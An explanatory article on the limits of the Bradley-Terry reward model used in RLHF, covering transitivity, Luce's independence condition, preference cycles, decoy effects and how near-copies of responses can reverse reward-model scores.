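# Limits of the Bradley-Terry reward model, and alternatives that judge responses as a group

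## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model assume about preferences?

A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score a language model's responses. Developers use one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method best known from ChatGPT, people make many such comparisons, a reward model learns to predict them, and developers then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives each response a single number. To predict comparisons from these numbers, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics in which the difference between two responses' numbers determines how often people prefer one to the other.

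*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo system still used to rate chess players is closely related. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. The approximation leaves things out, and a few lines of arithmetic show most of them.

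### How comparisons become a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the procedure that later work kept. For each Reddit post, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including the policy (the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt), and asked people to pick the better summary of a pair. They trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a given summary was the better one, then used its output as the reward for training the policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators and used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model.

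The reward model starts out as a language model itself. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word), and trained what remained to output a single number. That number is the score r(A) of response A to the given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then states:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

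P(A over B) is the preference probability, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn judgement favours A over B. The logistic function σ turns a gap of any size into a number between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero into 50%. Training minimises the log-loss, averaged over all judgements:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. Over many judgements of a single pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of people who chose A. If 73 people in 100 favour A, then A should score about one point higher. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, as Lambert points out, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

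### How the score steers a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling: draw N responses to a prompt, score each, and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. In RLHF, developers change the policy's parameters so as to maximise:

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

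When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result that the exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the trained policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and at β = 0.5 it produces the top response 87% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since its job is to pick out the good response. That is correct for best-of-N, but it is less convincing for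 a policy trained with a KL penalty, because stretching a gap moves probability from one response to another even when the order stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption without training a separate reward model. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using β times the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model as the score.

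*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A response's training signal therefore depends on the other responses in its group, even though the reward model scores each response alone. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) considers this scheme a natural match for reward models trained on comparisons.

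### What one number per response implies

Take the three responses again, and call them A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Score gap | Odds | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |

The odds in the last row are the product of the odds in the first two, because gaps add and odds are exponentials of gaps. Two of the probabilities therefore determine the third. Suppose annotators split 73 to 27 on the first two pairs and 60 to 40 on A against C. Their preferences rank the responses consistently, with A first and C last, but no three scores can reproduce all three splits.

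Hamilton and colleagues call this rule the transitivity of odds and credit it to the statistician I. J. Good. Conversely, whenever odds multiply in this way, there are scores that produce them. If C has a score of zero and every other response's score is the logarithm of its odds against C, the scores give the correct odds for every remaining pair. Preference probabilities therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if and only if they obey this rule.

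Ordinary transitivity follows from the scores. If most people prefer A to B, then r(A) > r(B), since σ exceeds one half only for a positive gap. If most people prefer B to C, then r(B) > r(C). Hence r(A) > r(C), and the model has to predict that most people prefer A to C. It also has to predict a majority at least as large as the larger of the other two, since the gap between A and C is the sum of two positive gaps. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this stronger property strong stochastic transitivity. Neither property depends on the logistic curve, since any increasing function of the score gap rules out the same cycles. For example, the Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a normal curve instead. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 89% prefer A to C, while Bradley-Terry predicts 88%.

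A cycle here means that most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Individual votes can be circular by chance even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. If three different people each judge a different pair from the table, their votes will be circular about one time in eight, or one time in four if the three scores are equal. A few inconsistent votes in a data set are therefore not evidence against the model.

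The assumption reduces the number of free parameters needed to describe preferences. Fang and colleagues note that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities, while the model has n − 1 free parameters, because one of the n scores only sets the zero point. Three responses have 3 probabilities and 2 parameters, nine have 36 and 8, and a hundred have 4,950 and 99.

Reward modelling would be difficult without a simplifying assumption of this kind, because each response is compared so few times. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by people's votes between their answers. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate one score each. In reward-model data, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. That single result isn't enough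 to estimate its score, so the reward model has to predict the score from the text, using what it has learned from other comparisons. This makes it a regression, and it is why a reward model can score responses that no annotator has read. Data of this kind also never include all three pairings of any three responses, so they can't be used to test directly whether anyone's preferences are transitive.

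Sun and colleagues also spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever response then comes out higher. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every prompt and every pair. The same formula can be derived by placing the randomness within a single annotator whose judgments vary, but this version shows that a preference probability of 73% may reflect disagreement between people. Annotators often disagree in practice. Ouyang and colleagues report that theirs agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The score does not record whether a small gap reflects firm but opposing opinions or weak preferences.

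### Choices among three or more

Annotators can also choose the best of several responses, or rank them all. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same scores to this case. The probability of choosing response i from a set S is:

P(i from S) = exp(r(i)) / sum of exp(r(k)) over all k in S

When S contains two responses, this formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. To find the probability of a ranking, the model calculates the probability that the top response is chosen from the full set, removes that response, repeats the calculation for the next one, and multiplies the probabilities. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that annotators choose A first 67% of the time and then B over C 73% of the time, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49%.

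Dividing the probability of choosing A by the probability of choosing B cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't depend on any third response. The odds of A against B are therefore 2.72 to 1 whether the choice is between those two alone or also includes C, or C and fifty others. This is Luce's independence condition, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce the proof that the condition is equivalent to the formula, so any complete system of choice probabilities that satisfies the condition has the Plackett-Luce form for some set of scores.

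Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection to Luce's condition, the red bus and blue bus example. A commuter takes the car or a red bus with equal probability. The company then adds a blue bus, identical except for the paint. Intuitively, the car should keep its probability of one half, and the two buses should split the other half. But Luce's condition requires the car and the red bus to stay at even odds, and since the buses are equally attractive, every option gets one third. The example is relevant to language models because a policy that samples several responses to one prompt will often produce near-copies of the same answer.

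Some developers train reward models with the Plackett-Luce formula directly, and Lambert names the early Starling models as an example. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses how well one can learn a reward this way. The more familiar practice is to break each ranking into pairs. To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and applied the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to every pair. At first they shuffled the pairs into one data set, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from one ranking are highly correlated. They then kept all pairs from a prompt in one training step and averaged their losses. This prevented the overfitting and saved computation, since the reward model processed each response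 only once.

A ranking cannot contain a cycle. The pairwise preferences taken from an annotator's ranking are therefore consistent before the reward model is fitted, even if the annotator would have answered inconsistently when comparing the pairs one at a time.

### What the scores can miss

*Cycles.* Fang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as a simple example of preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. For every possible reward model, the log-loss is also the same whichever way a cycle runs. Suppose a data set has three judgements on one prompt, A over B, B over C and C over A, and we reverse all three. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the reversal changes the total loss by the sum of the three score gaps, which is zero around a cycle. Hamilton and colleagues use the same reversal to connect the Bradley-Terry model with win counts, because each competitor loses one win and gains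 another, leaving the totals unchanged. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cycles among the ways in which human preferences depart from the model.

*Dependence on the options shown.* A reward model computes r(A) from the prompt and A alone, so its prediction for A against B stays the same when an annotator also sees C. If people's preference between A and B depends on which other responses they see, which psychologists call a context effect, the scores can't capture this however much data the model is trained on. A pair preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, can represent a cycle among A, B and C, but it can't capture context effects either, because C is not an input when it compares A and B.

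*Choices among three or more responses can carry information that pairs do not.* Suppose half the annotators in a divided group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a mixed group all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both groups, so a reward model fitted to pairs gives the three responses equal scores in both. Yet if each person picks a favourite from all three, nobody in the divided group picks B, while a third of the mixed group does. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result of this type from Qin and colleagues, that when annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different types of annotator, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

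But complete rankings are not enough if the model still gives each response a single score. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to the divided group's rankings gives B the highest score, because B never comes last, and predicts that 41% of people will choose B first, when in fact nobody does.

The divided group also violates Luce's independence condition without any context effect, since no annotator's preferences change. People split evenly between A and B when those are the only options, but when C is added, half choose A and nobody chooses B. Pooled data may therefore violate Luce's condition because people respond to the other options or because they disagree with each other. Distinguishing these causes requires repeated choices by the same annotators from different sets of options.

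## How common are cycles in human preferences?

Like violations of Luce's condition, cycles in pooled data are hard to interpret because different causes can produce the same pattern. One person may hold cyclic preferences. Several people may each have a consistent ranking and still produce a cycle when their votes are added up. A small sample can also show a cycle by chance when neither the individuals nor the group has one, and only this kind of cycle disappears with more data. If individuals are consistent, separate scores for each person would represent their preferences, but no set of scores can represent the preferences of a person who has cyclic ones.

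### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

Suppose three voters rank three responses as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although no individual voter's preferences do. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

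The three rankings don't have to be equally common. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes the general case, where the cycle appears whenever each ranking is held by less than half of the population. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, for example, 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

If each person ranks responses A, B and C consistently, the group can't produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceed two-thirds. Each person's ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three preference probabilities across the group add up to between 1 and 2. Three majorities above two-thirds would add up to more than 2.

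One person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way if accuracy, clarity and brevity take the place of the three voters. A person who chooses whichever response is better on two of the three criteria then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical model of this kind by Makhijani and Ugander, in which the option that wins on most attributes wins the comparison. Psychologists have studied whether people really choose this way, mostly with gambles.

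### Experiments on individuals

The best-known experiment, in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
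| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference and take the larger prize, preferring gamble 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on. Between gambles 1 and 5 the difference in probability is obvious, and he expected them to choose gamble 5, which would complete the cycle. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 whose answers leaned towards this pattern. They then chose between every pair 20 times over several weeks. For most of them, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the cycle.

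Because Tversky screened the participants, the experiment can show that such people exist but not how common they are. He also chose the gambles to provoke cycles, so even an unscreened group would have provided little evidence about everyday choices.

It is also debatable whether the eight students had cyclic preferences, since 20 choices per pair are few enough for cycles to appear by chance. Suppose someone chooses A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, which fits the Bradley-Terry model almost exactly. After 20 independent choices per pair, this person's majority choices have about a 9% chance of forming a cycle. After 200 per pair, the chance is about 0.6%. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the significance test for Tversky's data in *Statistical issues in measurement* (1985) and found a clear violation of transitivity in only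 one of the eight students.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows the effect of sample size in a setting that doesn't involve human preferences. Eight language models played the party game Werewolf, and their head-to-head results contained cycles when fewer games were counted. No cycles remained when all 31,472 games were included.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), made a different objection, which larger samples don't remove. A person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. If the three voters in the Condorcet table are replaced by one person on three occasions, that person will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The frequencies are cyclic even though the person's ranking is consistent on every occasion. The limit on the sum of three probabilities applies here too and can be used as a test, because a mixture of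 consistent rankings can't produce a sum above 2 or below 1. For up to five options, if every trio passes this test, some mixture of rankings must fit. Regenwetter and his co-authors reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, and concluded that the data in many of them are compatible with transitive preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models, whose choices can look cyclic when repeated answers based on several coherent orderings are pooled.

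However, being compatible with transitive preferences is weak evidence of them. Someone who holds a cyclic preference but errs on one choice in three would follow the cycle two-thirds of the time on each pair, and would also pass the test. If all combinations of three preference probabilities were equally likely, two-thirds of them would pass. The reanalysis undermines the claim that Tversky proved cyclic preferences exist, but it doesn't show that his participants' preferences were transitive.

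In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani tried to distinguish nontransitive preferences from noise by using response times as well as choices. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so response times give information about the strength of a preference that choices alone do not. Applying the method to two existing datasets, they concluded that a sizeable proportion of the transitivity violations reflected genuinely nontransitive preferences, which no model of random noise around fixed utilities could explain. Because this is a proportion of the violations, we can infer little from it about how many people have such preferences or how often they affect ordinary choices.

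So some people probably do have cyclic preferences in some settings. Cycles could plausibly occur with language-model responses too, since two responses, like two gambles, can differ slightly on one quality and a lot on another, and an annotator may overlook the slight difference. But reading two long answers is quite different from choosing between two gambles, so cycles could be more or less common among annotators.

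### A theorem that makes cycles almost certain

A mathematical argument suggests that cycles should be nearly universal in the preferences of groups. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a response score higher than another, by any amount, whenever a majority prefers it. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model imposes. If no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check sets of three.

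They then assume that every labeler has a strict ranking of all n responses and that labelers draw their rankings independently. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With three labelers and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them give a cycle, so the probability is 1 in 18. A larger set of responses can be divided into trios that don't overlap. Each trio independently has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the probability that none of k trios has a cycle is (17/18)^k, which shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

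| Responses | Separate trios | Probability of a cycle is at least | Average number of cyclic trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 9 | 3 | 16% | 4.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 44% | 226 |
| 100 | 33 | 85% | 8,983 |

The last column also counts overlapping trios, so it grows much faster. The bounds in the third column are therefore very conservative for large sets.

The weak point is the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under it, people as a whole are split exactly 50 to 50 on every pair of responses, so any majority depends on which labelers happened to take part. Hiring more labelers doesn't make cycles rarer, because the winning margins shrink as the panel grows. The probability that a given trio is cyclic rises from 5.6% with three labelers to 8.8% in the limit.

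Liu and colleagues recognise that this assumption is often unrealistic and prove a more general version, in which each response has a positive weight and labelers draw rankings where better responses tend to come first. If the weights stay between two fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one as the number of responses grows. They take this as evidence that reward models can't capture human preferences.

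But the rankings in the general version have the same probabilities as in the Plackett-Luce model, with each weight equal to the exponential of a score. A randomly drawn labeler who ranks responses this way puts one above another with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so the population as a whole has no cycle. The theorem's cycles arise because the proof takes majorities among a fixed number of labelers while the number of responses goes to infinity. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, three labelers produce a cyclic majority 1.1% of the time, and 101 labelers do so less than one time in a million.

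How much this matters depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent. If the three people are the whole group that counts, such as a committee choosing a house style, a cycle in their majority preferences is real and no score can reproduce it. If they are a sample from a larger public, which is the usual reason for hiring annotators, the cycle is sampling error and the reward model should smooth it out. In that case, the Bradley-Terry model is correct in the setting the theorem describes.

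Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation that doesn't depend on small panels. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and one in sixteen (about 6%) of all possible divisions of the population among those rankings gives a cycle. Cycles therefore don't require an unlikely coincidence. But this figure is only a starting point for estimating how common they are, because it treats every division as equally likely, including those where people are spread evenly over the rankings. Annotators who compare a correct answer with a wrong one are not spread evenly. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which fits several models to election data and to a dataset of rankings called Jester, remarks that large amounts of intransitivity are empirically rare in pairwise competitions.

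A cycle in a large set also doesn't have to affect which response is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats all three. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option, so a scoring system that ranks it first gets the most important choice right. Liu and colleagues also note that labelers typically rank only a few responses, which is far from the case where the theorem is strongest.

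### What people's votes on responses show

It is hard to find published figures for how often human judgements of responses to the same prompt form cycles. The closest evidence, from votes on Chatbot Arena, is about cycles among language models rather than among individual responses.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies voting methods to 33,000 Arena conversations involving 20 models. It describes a cycle among three of them, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b, in which one pairwise win has a margin of 2 and another a margin of 33. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the average pair has about 174 conversations. With that many votes between two evenly matched models, luck alone typically produces a margin of about 13. The margin of 2 could therefore easily be luck, which leaves the whole cycle in doubt even though the margin of 33 is hard to attribute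 to luck. Twenty models also make 1,140 possible trios, so a few accidental cycles would be unsurprising.

Even a well-established cycle among models would not imply a cycle among responses. Suppose that, from best to worst, the models rank A, B, C for code, B, C, A for essays and C, A, B for mathematics. If visitors ask for all three equally often and agree about quality, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. This is the Condorcet table again, with types of prompt as the voters. A reward model can represent these preferences because its score depends on the prompt, so it can score A's code high and A's essays low.

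The way Arena collects votes adds to the problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor writes the prompt, while the platform picks the two models and changes how often it picks each one as models come and go. The three comparisons in a cycle may therefore come from different people, who asked different questions in different months. It is also hard to learn much about individuals from the data. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had received around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each.

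Other datasets rule out individual cycles by design, as the InstructGPT rankings do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings, which its researchers converted into wins and losses between models. If someone rates A at 80, B at 60 and C at 40, the resulting comparisons are consistent, even if that person's choices in three separate comparisons would have formed a cycle. Pooled ratings from many people can still form a cycle, but only of the Condorcet type.

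Another obstacle is that, as Spearing and colleagues point out, there is no established measure of how much intransitivity a dataset contains. They propose measuring how far the log odds for each pair lie from the Bradley-Terry prediction. By that measure, the annotators who split 73 to 27 on A against B and on B against C, but 60 to 40 on A against C, are intransitive, even though their preferences form no cycle. Spearing and colleagues' own model, which allows such deviations, predicted baseball results better than the Bradley-Terry model in all nine seasons they studied. A better fit is evidence that the Bradley-Terry odds are wrong, but it doesn't show how common cycles are. Papers that use "intransitive" for both cycles and deviations from the Bradley-Terry odds make cycles sound better documented than they are.

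Many alignment papers nevertheless give cycles as a reason to abandon scores, and usually support the claim with a citation. Pásztor and colleagues state that researchers have observed cyclic preferences in human data, citing a 2023 survey of open problems in RLHF and work by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, whose method uses choice frequencies and response times. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study of voters in a large electorate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs its cycles by switching between rating criteria, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concerns AI judges. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) suggests that most of the cycles in its preference data are noise.

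Researchers could measure cycles directly. They would take three responses to one prompt, ask the same annotators to judge each of the three pairs separately, and repeat some questions later to estimate how often people contradict themselves. For a Condorcet cycle with two-thirds majorities, about 70 independent judgements per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting any given majority, so each prompt would need about 210 judgements. If the majorities were only 55%, each pair would need nearly 800.

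## Does the choice between two responses depend on what else is offered?

People can reveal a cycle among three responses by comparing two at a time. Other problems appear only when people choose among three or more responses at once. These choices can violate Luce's independence condition in several ways. A near-copy of response B splits B's votes, and near-copies are almost unavoidable with text. A decoy, an option clearly worse than B, can make B more popular. An extreme option can do the same for whichever option it leaves in the middle. The evidence on both of these effects comes mostly from consumer research, and the evidence for the decoy effect has weakened in recent years.

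### Near-copies of a response

The red and blue bus example is the usual version of an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu made in 1960 in a review of Luce's book. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for text. The responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs while half prefer cats. As with the buses, a Plackett-Luce model with equal scores predicts that each response will be chosen a third of the time, but a split of 50% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "feline" is more plausible.

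The error grows with the number of copies. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, so A scores one point higher, and people regard all copies of B as interchangeable.

| Copies of B on offer | Plackett-Luce prediction for A | Share choosing A if copies count as one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 58% | 73% |
| 3 | 48% | 73% |
| 10 | 21% | 73% |

With three copies, the model predicts that most people will choose some version of B, although nearly three-quarters of them prefer A.

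Nobody's preference between dogs and cats changes in this example, so it isn't a context effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text can't satisfy Luce's condition, because any response has virtually equivalent alternatives. This is hard to dispute, since most answers of a few sentences can be reworded in many ways without anyone liking them more or less.

Data on real choices also violate the condition. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) tests it on SFWork and SFShop, two standard datasets about how people around San Francisco travel to work and to the shops, and strongly rejects it in both. The test compares the Luce model with a larger one in which each option can raise or lower the appeal of every other. Disagreement between travellers alone could explain the result.

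Seshadri and colleagues also prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the parameters of their larger model. Suppose people choose a, b and c 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Under Luce's condition, they must choose a over b by 8 to 1 when c is absent, but without the condition any split between a and b is possible. Likewise, without the condition, the pairwise comparisons used to train most reward models contain no information about how adding a third response would change people's choices.

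### Decoys and compromises

A near-copy of an option tends to take votes from it. But Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that adding a similar but worse option can increase the original's share of votes, which is now known as the attraction effect.

| Beer | Price | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
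| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is better than the decoy at the same price, so there is no reason to buy the decoy. The competitor is also better than the decoy, but it costs more. In the experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, with and without decoys. Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. Decoys like the one in the table, which equal the target on its strong attribute and are worse on its weak one, added about 13 points. Decoys that matched the target on its weak attribute and were worse on its strong one added 4 points. When 93 students chose again two weeks later without decoys, the difference was smaller. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to students repeating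 their earlier answers.

Such an increase is more informative than an ordinary violation of Luce's condition, because disagreement between people can't produce it. Someone with a fixed ranking who picks the target from three options would also pick it if the decoy were removed. In a population of such people, adding an option can therefore never raise an existing option's share, however much their rankings differ. Choice theorists call this property regularity. If a decoy reliably raises the target's share, pooled data are enough to show that some people choose differently because the decoy is there.

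In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular because a new option makes it the middle one. If a shop sells one beer at $1.80 and another at $2.60, the second is the expensive choice. If the shop adds a better beer at $3.40, the $2.60 beer becomes a moderate choice, and more people may prefer it to the cheapest. A medium-length answer could benefit in the same way when it appears between a very short one and a very long one.

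However, later research casts doubt on how far the attraction effect extends beyond tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, gave people a choice between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy that offered a 28% chance of $30. When they gave the chances as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, much as Tversky had in his experiment on cycles, the share went from 34% to 35%. The effect also depended on presentation when people chose between television sets. A decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when people saw picture quality as a number, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when they saw sample pictures. The drop was only marginally significant, and in a much larger survey with pictures the decoy had no effect in either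 direction.

Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of their five tests with purely numerical options. They found no such effect in any of the 27 studies in which people could experience at least one attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. They also failed to reproduce several earlier results with realistic products. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) reliably produced the effect in 11 of 91 attempts.

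Annotators read responses instead of comparing numbers in a table, so there is little reason to expect a strong attraction effect in preference data. Asking them to rate each response before choosing might restore some of the effect. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate the picture quality of each television first, a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%, but a similar test with gambles showed no effect.

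### How near-copies can reverse the scores

Near-copies are a bigger concern for reward models because they can put the scores in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues consider a population in which 60% of people prefer one type of response, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same type. Suppose annotators pick a favourite from two responses of the popular type and one of the unpopular type. The 60% divide their choices evenly between the two popular responses, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40%. A Plackett-Luce reward model reproduces these shares by scoring the unpopular response ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than each popular one. A policy trained on these scores moves towards the type that most people like less. If annotators had seen one response of each type, their choices would have split 60 to 40 and the popular type would have scored 0.41 higher.

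If both types had equal scores, the model would predict that annotators choose the popular type as often as it appears among the options. The model therefore scores the popular type lower whenever people choose it less often than that. Xu and colleagues assume that the reference policy generates all n responses shown to an annotator, and that each has a probability ζ of being the popular type. Among sets that contain both types, the average share of popular responses is:

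F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

They prove that, with three or more responses and enough data, the scores favour the unpopular type if F(ζ) is greater than the share of people who like the popular one. With two responses, F(ζ) is one half for any ζ, so the scores favour the popular type whenever a majority likes it. If the reference policy produces the popular type 80% of the time, F(ζ) is 60% for three responses, 66% for four and 78% for ten. A reference policy that already favours what most people like makes the error more likely, because it fills the sets with near-copies of the popular response.

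In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the trained policy eventually produces only the unpopular type. This extreme result depends on their KL penalty, which has less effect as the dataset grows. If the penalty were fixed, a score gap of 0.29 in favor of the unpopular type would reduce the popular type's share of the policy's responses from 80% to 75% with β = 1, or to 18% with β = 0.1.

The error also arises only with a particular kind of data, in which annotators see three or more responses and name only their favourite. Xu and colleagues give the example of tools that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one. Pairwise comparisons don't cause the error, either for an ordinary reward model or for DPO. Nor do complete rankings if developers break them into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, since a popular response then beats an unpopular one 60% of the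 time. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to complete rankings of the same three responses also gives the right order, though it predicts a 67% preference instead of 60%.

They suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help. But if developers know only which response won, and count it as beating each of the others, the conversion changes nothing in the example. Against the unpopular response, each popular response wins in 30% of cases and loses in 40%, which gives the same wrong gap of 0.29. The pairs leave out the fact that people who chose one popular response also preferred the other to the unpopular one.

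Xu and colleagues tested the argument on a real reward model using a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether it saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on 800 of the pairs predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs, but one trained on 800 sets of four did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

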